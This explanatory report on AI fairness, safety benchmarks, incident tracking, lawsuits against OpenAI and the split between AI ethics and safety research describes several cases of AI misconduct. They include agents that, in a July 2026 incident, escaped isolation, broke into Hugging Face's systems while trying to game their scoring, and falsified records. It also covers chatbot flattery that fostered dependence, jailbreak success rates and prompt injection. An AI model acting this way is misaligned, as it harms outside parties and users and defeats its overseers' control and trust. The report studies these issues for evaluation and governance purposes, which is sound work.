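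Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected for the old bias in training and then got better at correcting it. Their results are consistent with that explanation but don't test it, and only one model represents 2023.

A different audit found the opposite pattern for sex. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Every model gave higher estimates for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. Besides having different names, the men's résumés used words such as "decisive" and the women's words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. When the wording was the same for both sexes, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played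 an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert.

Roy and colleagues found that names caused little or no bias in four models, including names associated with Indian castes, but they used only 210 résumés. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found large effects in six openly available models, where the wording of the job advertisement changed how the models scored women and non-white candidates. That audit stated each candidate's group explicitly, and this label was the main cause of the effects.

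The audits therefore disagree partly because they measured different things. A model might invite more women to interview and still suggest lower salaries for them, so an employer has to test the output it will use, with its own prompts and advertisements. Even then, a test with paired names detects only a reaction to the name. Real applicants from different groups also differ in their schools, addresses and career breaks, and a model that passes the paired test can still reject one group more often because of these differences.

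## Safety: preventing harm to users and the public

The lender could treat every group of customers alike and still harm people in all of them. Safety work tries to prevent such harm, but different groups use the word "safety" in four ways. Engineers mean that a system in use does not fail in ways that hurt people. Companies that run chatbots often mean protecting users from harmful content and other bad effects. People who worry about weapons and hacking mean stopping anyone from misusing a model's dangerous capabilities. Many alignment researchers mean keeping AI systems under human control.

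| Meaning | What counts as a failure | Example at the lender | How people test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering safety | The system malfunctions in use and someone suffers harm | The assistant confirms a new payment date but never records it, and the customer can't pay her rent | Trials under normal conditions and with deliberate faults; monitoring in use |
| Harmful content and effects on users | The system's replies harm the person using it | The assistant agrees with a desperate customer that her situation is hopeless | Benchmarks of risky prompts; studies of long conversations |
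| Misuse | The system gives someone serious help in harming others | A customer gets the assistant to write software for breaking into accounts | Measuring what the model can do without safeguards; trying to get past the safeguards |
| Loss of human control | An agent takes significant actions that nobody directed and that break its operator's rules | The assistant disables an approval step that was slowing it down | Simulated tasks that give the agent a chance to break rules; review of its actions |

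### Testing for each kind of failure

Engineering safety has the most settled methods. In an example from Stanford HAI, the operators of an industrial control system simulate attacks and sensor failures, monitor the system in real time, and set it to return to manual control when readings become too abnormal.

Ruling out rare failures takes a lot of testing. Suppose the lender wants to show that its assistant mishandles fewer than one payment change in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 30,000. The lender would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident, and the trials would have to resemble real use.

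Harm to users is harder to test for because it can occur when everything works as designed. Many people like a chatbot that agrees with them, but agreement can be dangerous for someone who is delusional. Stanford HAI describes a study by Zhang and colleagues of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from an online community for users of the companion chatbot Replika. The harms ranged from verbal abuse to encouragement of self-harm, and some users went along with harmful behaviour because they trusted or relied on the chatbot. People chose which excerpts to share, so the study can't measure how common these harms are. It does show a kind of harm that most safety frameworks leave out because they assess a chatbot's outputs and not the relationship a user forms with it.

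To assess the risk of misuse, testers need to know what a model can do and how easily someone can get it to do it. A model that lacks information about making weapons is fairly safe even with weak safeguards, but a very capable model needs strong ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under their frontier safety frameworks, developers also test models for dangerous capabilities to decide whether to release them.

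Tests for loss of control usually put an agent in a simulated workplace and record whether it breaks rules to finish its task. They depend on the simulation containing the agent and on accurate records, and neither is guaranteed with a capable agent.

### How a safety benchmark produces a grade

Most published safety scores come from benchmarks of risky prompts. One of the most thoroughly documented is AILuminate, from MLCommons, an association of companies and researchers that develops AI benchmarks. Version 1.0 covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, weapons, self-harm, hate, and financial or medical advice (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025).

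1. Outside suppliers write the prompts. There are 24,000, half for developers to practise on and half for official grading, with 1,000 per hazard in each half. Some imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful. Others imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher.
2. The system answers each prompt once, with no follow-up.
3. A panel of language models judges whether each answer violates a written standard, and people check a small share of the judgements.
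4. MLCommons calculates the percentage of violating answers, S, and divides it by the percentage for a reference system:

S* = S_system / S_reference

MLCommons takes the reference from the two best-scoring models that are fairly open and have fewer than 15 billion parameters, using the worse of their two scores. The table shows what the grades would mean if the reference gave violating answers to 240 of the 12,000 official prompts (2%).

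| Grade | Rule | Violating answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S is at most 0.1% | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | S* is at most 0.5 | 13 to 120 |
| Good | S* is between 0.5 and 1.5 | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | S* is at least 1.5 but below 3 | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | S* is 3 or more | 720 or more |

Every grade except Excellent is relative to the reference's figure. A system with 200 violating answers would get Good here, where the reference has 240. If better small models later cut the reference's figure to 120, the same system would get Fair.

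The panel of language models also makes mistakes. Its designers prioritized catching violating answers, so it often flags acceptable ones. Suppose a system gives 100 violating answers and the panel catches them all, but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 11,900. The measured total would be 338, including 238 false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the reference's score has the same bias, so much of the error cancels out in the ratio. Even so, the margin of error for a single system can span more than one grade.

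### What the grade leaves out

A hazard is a possible source of harm, while risk also depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. AILuminate measures hazardous answers. To estimate the risk from its assistant, the lender would also need to know how often its customers ask questions like those in the benchmark and what they do with the answers. Even if a system gave no violating answers to the 1,000 prompts on one hazard, its true violation rate on similar prompts could still be about 0.3%.

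The benchmark grades financial, medical, legal and electoral advice by whether it includes a disclaimer, not by whether it is correct, so correct advice without a disclaimer would fail. If the lender's assistant told a customer that missed payments never affect a credit record, and added that she should consult a professional, the answer would pass. The benchmark also doesn't test for bias, and it can't detect harm that builds up over a conversation, because each test ends after one answer.

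The test also leaves out expert attackers. In a preliminary study described by Ghosh and colleagues, the company PRISM Eval adapted its attacks to the model it was testing and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons later built a separate test for deliberate attacks, and its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade under attack than in ordinary use. Of these, 29 fell by one grade and six by two, including five that went from Good to Poor. No system scored above Good under attack.

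Even a system rated Good could give violating answers to more than one prompt in five. On the scale that MLCommons published with these results, Good covers systems with between 7.7% and 23.1% violating answers. MLCommons did not name the systems, so the lender can't use the results to choose a supplier.

Comparing suppliers by other published results is not much easier. Stanford HAI found that on HELM Safety, another set of tests, most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98, which may be too narrow a range to distinguish them. It also found that leading developers seldom report results on the same responsible AI benchmarks, although they run internal tests.

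### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects real-world cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. It recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, but 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, 55% more than the year before.

The rate of harm per use could have fallen even as the count rose 55%, because people used AI more in 2025 and journalists may have paid it more attention. Human editors review the database's submissions, many of which are based on press reports. Stanford HAI notes that this makes the records more reliable but favours prominent cases and English-language media.

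The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches news in many languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The totals differ mainly because the two projects use different search methods and inclusion rules. Both totals have risen sharply, which is better evidence of a real increase than either total alone, but both depend on press coverage.

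Counting incidents also gives very different events equal weight. Stanford HAI's examples from 2025 include the chatbot Grok praising Hitler after an update relaxed its filters, and fraudsters using fake videos of the actor Jin Dong to get money from his fans. Developers could prevent failures like Grok's by testing updates before release, but such testing would do little to stop fraudsters from misusing AI tools that may have worked as intended.

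Incident counts based on press reports probably miss most failures inside companies. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Journalists may also never hear about harm to users, especially when it happens in a private conversation.

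### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The suits are separate but coordinated, and they share long passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, for presenting its products as safe when they were harmful.

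In lawsuits against OpenAI, eight states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and collected children's data without proper consent. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, as Scripps News reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

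In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and would keep adding safeguards, though it said no system could be perfect. It also called for policies that cover the whole industry rather than one company. In August, it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections and parental controls.

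The new version complicates the case because, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes, all the alleged incidents may predate it. The states doubt that it is any less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended.

The states still have to prove their allegations. Because they are suing under consumer protection law, much may depend on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time. Safety benchmarks might not settle the case. A poor score would not prove that ChatGPT harmed a particular person, and doing well on single prompts would be weak evidence that it does not reinforce a delusion over weeks of conversation.

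Besides alleging harm to users, the suits accuse OpenAI of creating agents that hacked other companies and deceived people. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents. The complaints about agents refer largely to an incident in July. California sued in November, and its attorney general called the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News in *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

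### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Without being instructed to, some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by accident and were looking for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked, whereas The Decoder had reported soon after the break-in that they were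 trying to steal the test's solutions. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but the company could remove non-public information from their report. They had more than a thousand very long records to examine and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records the investigators checked. Evidence about loss of control is therefore less reliable than a benchmark score, because the tester controls a benchmark's inputs and outputs.

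OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A safety check just before release would therefore have come too late.

### Where the line between safety and security fails

People sometimes use "safety" to mean protecting people from harm by the system, and "security" to mean protecting the system from attackers. This distinction works for simple cases. A fault that makes the assistant lose a customer's payment is a safety problem, and the theft of the lender's credit model is a security problem.

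Prompt injection is both a security problem and a safety problem. When a lender's assistant follows instructions hidden in a customer's invoice, a person has attacked the system, and the system has then harmed the customer. The lender therefore needs security measures to protect the customer from its own assistant.

Misuse does not fit either, because the recipients of a scam letter need protection from the fraudster who got the assistant to write it. The label can also change with the test conditions. MLCommons grades a harmful answer under ordinary use as a safety failure, but its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls resistance to the same kind of answer under attack "AI security".

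OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face's staff had to find the agents and shut them out whether or not a person was directing them, so for the company this was a security incident much like any other. Because nobody had directed the attack, it was also a control incident for OpenAI, as NIST, NSA and CISA use the term. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, announced that 15 states were treating it as a failure to ensure the safety of OpenAI's products.

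The two views lead to different remedies. Better isolation might have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have changed their tendency to cheat. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Developers also need to change how they train agents, which is work for alignment researchers rather than network engineers.

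The first two questions that separate the agendas, what is at stake and whether there is an adversary, work better than the saying. In the case of the hidden instructions, the customer is at risk and the sender is an adversary, so the lender needs both kinds of specialist. In the July break-in, another company was at risk and no person was behind the attack, so it was a safety failure at OpenAI even though the damage was to computers.

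### One agenda or several

The main argument for treating safety as one agenda is that its four meanings share the purpose of keeping people from harm. Real cases can also fall under more than one meaning. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusions and then helps him plan an attack, it has both harmed the user and assisted misuse. The attorneys general had some reason to put rogue agents and harm to teenagers in one complaint, since in both cases they accuse OpenAI of claiming more safety than its testing supported.

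But the work has little else in common. The harm may come from a fault, a product that works as designed, a malicious user, or the system's own unexpected actions. Engineers count malfunctions, while studying effects on users requires psychologists and long conversations. Misuse testing requires experts in weapons and hacking, and control testing requires people who can work out what an agent did and why. Success in one area is also poor evidence of success in another. For example, a model that refuses all 12,000 of AILuminate's official prompts might still break its operator's rules to finish a task.

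Safety is therefore better understood as one goal with at least four agendas under it. Privacy also includes several ideas, but its specialists at least share an interest in how information flows. A vendor who tells the lender that an assistant is "safe" has probably tested it for harmful content, because the common benchmarks measure that. The lender has connected the assistant to customers' accounts, so it also needs evidence about malfunctions and loss of control, and may have to do much of that testing itself.

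## The split between AI ethics and AI safety

Responsible AI researchers also belong to different communities. The "AI ethics" community focuses on present social harms and justice, while the "AI safety" community focuses on how capable systems could fail, be misused or escape human control. The AI safety community is narrower than the safety agenda, since an engineer who checks that a bank's payment software works would rarely count as a member.

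*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that a machine far more intelligent than people could wipe them out. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such fears into engineering problems such as reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole in the objective its developers gave it. AI ethics grew out of applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science.

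Because of these origins, the two communities look for different causes when a system does harm. Suppose the lender's credit model rejects too many applicants from one group who would have repaid. A safety researcher might blame the loss function, which has no term for such errors. An ethics researcher might ask why past lending was so unequal, and whether the lender should have built a model that reproduces it.

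Ethics researchers often complain that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from people AI already harms, while safety researchers often complain that ethics research gives advice too general to build on.

### The distraction argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, objected that the letter ignored harms AI was already causing, including the exploitation of workers, data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their systems produce.

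People still make this argument. As Mills (2026) reports in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick agreed in November 2026 that people should worry about an apocalypse, but feared they would neglect problems such as the effect of AI on jobs. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and blames the AI industry for the story that AI could destroy humanity.

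Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from statements like these:

1. Talk of existential risk, meaning mainly the risk of human extinction, has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
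2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one premise. Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the first premise. Their replies vary in strength. Readers should also know that Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute.

| Claimed effect | Reply | Weakness of the reply |
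|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry | The worry could still have added to the hype |
| Executives dominate policy debates | They already had money and influence, and tobacco and energy firms dominated debates by playing risks down | Executives might gain influence in both ways |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Companies also respond to present harms that hurt their brands, as Google did when it suspended Gemini's picture generator | One embarrassing product says little about lobbying |
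| Politicians legislate for future systems | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | The examples date from 2024 |

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not a fixed quantity. They cite a 2023 analysis in which public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as worry about extinction spread, and ethics organisations kept their funding. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely. For example, a country where AI-written falsehoods are widespread might respond badly to a pandemic, so work on misinformation would serve both ethics and safety.

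This reply works better for public concern than for funding. People can worry about both issues at once, but a foundation that funds one has less money left for the other.

### Whether people are distracted

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect the public. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three online experiments in 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated the risks and benefits of AI.

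Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised the belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 on the five-point scale. In the second, ratings of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). There was no such fall in the larger third experiment.

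Participants answered after reading a few headlines, so the experiments cannot rule out a slower effect from years of coverage. However, news coverage does not seem to neglect present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists put more weight than researchers on tangible harms such as misinformation and misuse.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The critics' strongest claims are about these institutional effects, and nobody has tested those claims nearly as well.

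Even if a diversion were proven, it might not be a mistake. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction at 5%. A 5% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, and anyone who believed the figure would want to divert some resources. Gebru and colleagues call such risks hypothetical and would presumably give the figure no weight. The two sides therefore disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, as well as about where attention goes.

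### The complaint that ethics is too general

Roytburg and Miller call the safety camp's complaint the scoping argument. Spelled out, it might run as follows:

1. Engineers can act on advice only if it tells them what to change or measure.
2. Ethics research mostly recommends broad values, such as justice and inclusivity, or reforms of institutions.
3. Nobody can turn such advice into changes to a model without settling disputes that the advice leaves open.
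4. Therefore, ethics research gives engineers little to build on.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from Munn (2022), a critic who is no ally of AI safety. In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, he argues that published principles are too vague to apply, that the technology industry mostly ignores ethics, and that companies face no penalty for breaking the principles. He cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues in which telling software developers to consider a professional code of ethics made no discernible difference to what they did. In interviews at five companies developing AI, everyone agreed that ethics mattered but said their development practices took no account of it.

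Munn also claims that writing principles diverts money and people from better work, such as auditing. This is the distraction argument, now made against AI ethics, and it needs the same evidence about where the resources would otherwise have gone.

The second premise is the weakest, because it treats lists of principles as the whole field. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) calls such criticism unfair, since communities are supposed to develop principles into standards and rules. Ethics researchers have also produced tools engineers can use, including fairness metrics, methods for auditing systems, and model cards, which are short documents describing a model's intended uses and performance.

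The first premise accounts only for engineers. A legislator can act on a demand that companies disclose their training data, and a manager can act on advice not to launch a product.

The third premise is mostly true, but the disputes are real and no formula would remove them. A lender that has promised to be fair still has to choose between conflicting fairness metrics. Safety researchers have the same difficulty with "human values". They often make the problem manageable by training a model on people's ratings of its answers, but they still have to decide whose ratings should count.

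The complaint is therefore fair about much of the practical guidance, but not about the field as a whole. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) cites a recent survey in which respondents found it particularly hard to turn ethical requirements into design measures. Toolkits meant to help are often too general to be useful or too rigid to fit a particular setting, according to *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026).

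### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller measured the split by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that concerned AI ethics or safety. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp.

They sorted the papers with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. Papers that matched only one list were assigned to that field, and the remaining 9.5% counted as mixed. They also used a language model to filter out papers about neither field. Sorting papers by vocabulary can mislead. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper about explaining loan refusals could count as safety research even if its author worked on discrimination. Researchers who studied the same problem in different words would also look further apart than they were.

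The 83.1% also seems to leave out the people in the middle. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record. Yet Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. Suppose there were 100 collaborations between the camps. These percentages would then imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and

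(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

This matches the published figure and leaves no room for collaborations with mixed authors. The calculation must have omitted these authors or assigned each to one camp, and either choice could make the split look wider than it is.

Roytburg and Miller also write that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but the figures behind this claim count authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random, the share was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most of this network whatever the labels, so the figure is weak evidence about how ethics and safety relate.

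The better evidence for a split is that chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are also far from one another.

### Four ways of dealing with the other camp

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's camp. They took 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly it discusses the other camp's positions, and on integration, meaning how far it combines the concerns of both.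 Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, so the combinations of high and low scores give four modes.

| Mode | What researchers do | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Leave the other camp's positions alone | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Put both camps' concerns side by side without discussing the disagreements | Low | High | 72 |
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other camp | High | Low | 32 |
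| Critical bridging | Set out the disagreements and look for shared problems | High | High | 59 |

Of the papers with an available full text, 95.4% showed disengagement. Confrontation was rare in both camps but more common in ethics (1.48% of papers) than in safety (0.34%). In one example from 2022, researchers argued that worries about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 has weakened that objection, although the agents involved ran mainly on an unreleased prototype.

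None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with adversarial robustness, a subject of 20.2% of the disengaged papers. At the same rate, about 12 of the bridging papers would have covered it. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it may partly reflect the kind of paper written on the subject. Someone reporting a new way to fool an image classifier has little reason to discuss how two research communities relate.

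The scores behind the percentages are less certain than they appear. To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. Their agreement with the model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the higher figures do not come from independent judgements.

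They also checked only 100 of the disengaged papers. Even if all 100 had been classified correctly, up to 3% of the rest could be wrong, which is about 100 papers and more than the whole bridging category. They also deliberately left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and is an obvious place to look for bridging papers.

### When silence is a fault

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the camps. But a paper that never mentions the other camp gets the lowest score for engagement, even if the omission isn't a deliberate refusal. For example, a researcher who studies stickers on road signs and doesn't mention hiring isn't refusing to discuss it.

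Most of the 95.4% probably reflects ordinary specialisation. Neither study compares ethics and safety with other neighbouring fields, such as two branches of medicine, so it is unclear whether this much separation is unusual. Separation also has benefits, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. It lets each community pursue its own ideas and spares researchers arguments that might never end.

The lack of communication between AI ethics and AI safety researchers does harm when one group already knows something the other needs, or when one group's solution worsens a problem the other is trying to solve. Such harm is most likely where both groups work on the same subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found four large areas of overlap that also matter to companies buying or building AI.

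| Shared problem | Typical question in AI ethics | Typical question in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Can the people affected understand and act on an explanation? | What happens inside the model, and can anyone monitor it? |
| Evaluation | Do tests reveal unfair outcomes? | Do tests reveal unreliability, misuse or loss of control? |
| Value learning | Whose values should a system follow? | How can a system learn what people want? |
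| Governance | Who is liable when a system does harm? | How can developers keep a system reliable and hard to misuse? |

Ethics and safety researchers could learn from each other's work on evaluation, since both have found that a test can measure the wrong thing. Ethics researchers have complained that many benchmarks do not clearly define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model is being truthful might instead detect whether a sentence contains a negation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think a joint account of what tests can prove is the largest opportunity for cooperation.

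Both camps already work on value learning. Moral reasoning is a subject of 30.5% of the bridging papers but 9.9% of the disengaged ones. Authors who bridge the camps might use a safety technique, such as training on human ratings, to study whose values a system should adopt. Those who prefer confrontation doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target.

Other problems belong almost entirely to one camp. Ethics researchers study algorithms that manage workers, data collected without consent, environmental burdens, and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. Safety researchers study agents that tamper with their own rewards or collude with one another, systems that improve themselves, and chains of thought that do not match a model's actual reasoning.

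AI ethics and AI safety share some of the five agendas and divide others. Fairness belongs mostly to AI ethics, and loss of control to AI safety. Both fields work on explainability and privacy, including differential privacy. Security is closer to AI safety, though ethics researchers have also begun to study jailbreaks and poisoned data.

### Governments redraw the line

When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, it dropped bias, a central concern of AI ethics, from the institute's work. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on freedom of speech. The institute thus kept much of what AI safety researchers study. It still had its new name in December 2026.

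In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The next month, the White House told NIST to cut several subjects from its AI risk management framework, all of which AI ethics researchers study. The 2023 version stands until NIST completes the new one.

These decisions took official attention away from present harms in both countries, as Gebru and colleagues had feared, but neither government gave worry about extinction as its reason. British ministers cited national security, while the American instruction fitted the administration's wider opposition to diversity programmes. The United States also removed "safety" from its institute's name, which does not suggest that the safety camp had won.

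NIST's framework is voluntary, so removing a subject from it does not change any law against discrimination. A lender that used the shorter version as its only checklist could stop comparing refusal rates between groups and still be liable if its refusals were discriminatory.

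## How a technical fix for one concern can worsen another

Most technical fixes change either the data a model learns from or the way it learns, so they can affect properties they weren't meant to change. If the lender retrains its credit model to protect privacy, the new model may be less accurate for a minority, easier to fool or harder to explain.

Cresswell reviewed every pair among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of a model's uncertainty, and found that in each pair, a fix for either concern can harm the other. The review deliberately left out cases where a fix for one concern helps another, so it shows that conflicts are common, but not that they are more common than benefits.

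### Privacy and fairness

DP-SGD protects privacy during training by shrinking each example's gradient if it exceeds a cap, then adding noise. The cap reduces some groups' influence on the model more than others', because a model usually makes larger errors on groups with few training examples, and those examples therefore tend to have larger gradients.

Suppose a batch of 100 past loans includes 90 from a majority group, with gradients of size 0.8, and 10 from a minority group, with gradients of size 4. Gradients within each group point the same way, and the lender clips each gradient to a maximum size of C = 1.

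| | Majority total | Minority total | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | 90 × 0.8 = 72 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 40/112 = 36% |
| After clipping | 90 × 0.8 = 72 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10/82 = 12% |

The minority's influence is still slightly greater than its 10% share of the loans. But in ordinary training, large errors give a group extra influence until the model predicts it better, and clipping removes most of that extra influence. The noise also does more harm to the minority, because it is larger relative to a total of 10 than to the earlier total of 40.

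Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured the effect of differential privacy on the recognition of handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. Without privacy protection, the model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. Clipping gradients alone lowered the figure for the 8s to 93%, as did adding noise alone. Using both lowered it to 77%, while the figure for the 2s fell by only one percentage point.

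Clipping and noise together probably do so much more damage than either does alone because the rare digit's large gradients can overcome the noise unless clipping shrinks them. Training for longer used up more of the privacy budget without closing the gap. Larger batches narrowed the gap but also weakened privacy.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern with groups of people as with rare digits. They trained a model to classify gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned ones, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. In a test on tweets, it reduced accuracy more for African-American English than for Standard American English. They had deliberately unbalanced both datasets by about 60 to 1, so the gaps may be smaller in practice. Rarity also does not always lead to poor accuracy. In a test on wildlife photographs,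 the private model did well on reptiles although it had seen relatively few.

The lender could not simply give the minority's loans more weight, a common remedy for unequal accuracy. The privacy calculation is valid only if no example contributes more than C, and an example that counts five times breaks this limit.

Protecting privacy during training can also widen gaps between organisations. Stanford HAI describes Wasif and colleagues' study of federated learning between institutions. In a test on brain scans, stronger differential privacy reduced the accuracy of Alzheimer's diagnosis by 14.8 percentage points. Hospitals with less data were affected most, and their missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%. Two methods that used encryption instead of noise kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times the computing power. However, encrypting the hospitals' updates would not limit what the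 finished model reveals about a patient.

Fairness work can harm privacy. To compare loan refusal rates by race, a lender needs a record of each applicant's race, which a thief could steal. Training a model to do better on a small group can also make it memorise more about the group's members.

Fairness measures can make a model more or less vulnerable to membership inference, depending on the attack. Cresswell cites work in which such measures gave some protection against standard attacks, because they made the model behave more similarly across groups, but made it more vulnerable to attacks designed to take group membership into account. A lender that tested only against the standard attack could wrongly conclude that its fairer model was also more private.

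### Security and privacy

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer throughout a small region around each training example. The model may not do this around examples it has never seen. If its answers are unusually consistent around one person's record, an attacker has reason to think the record was in the training data.

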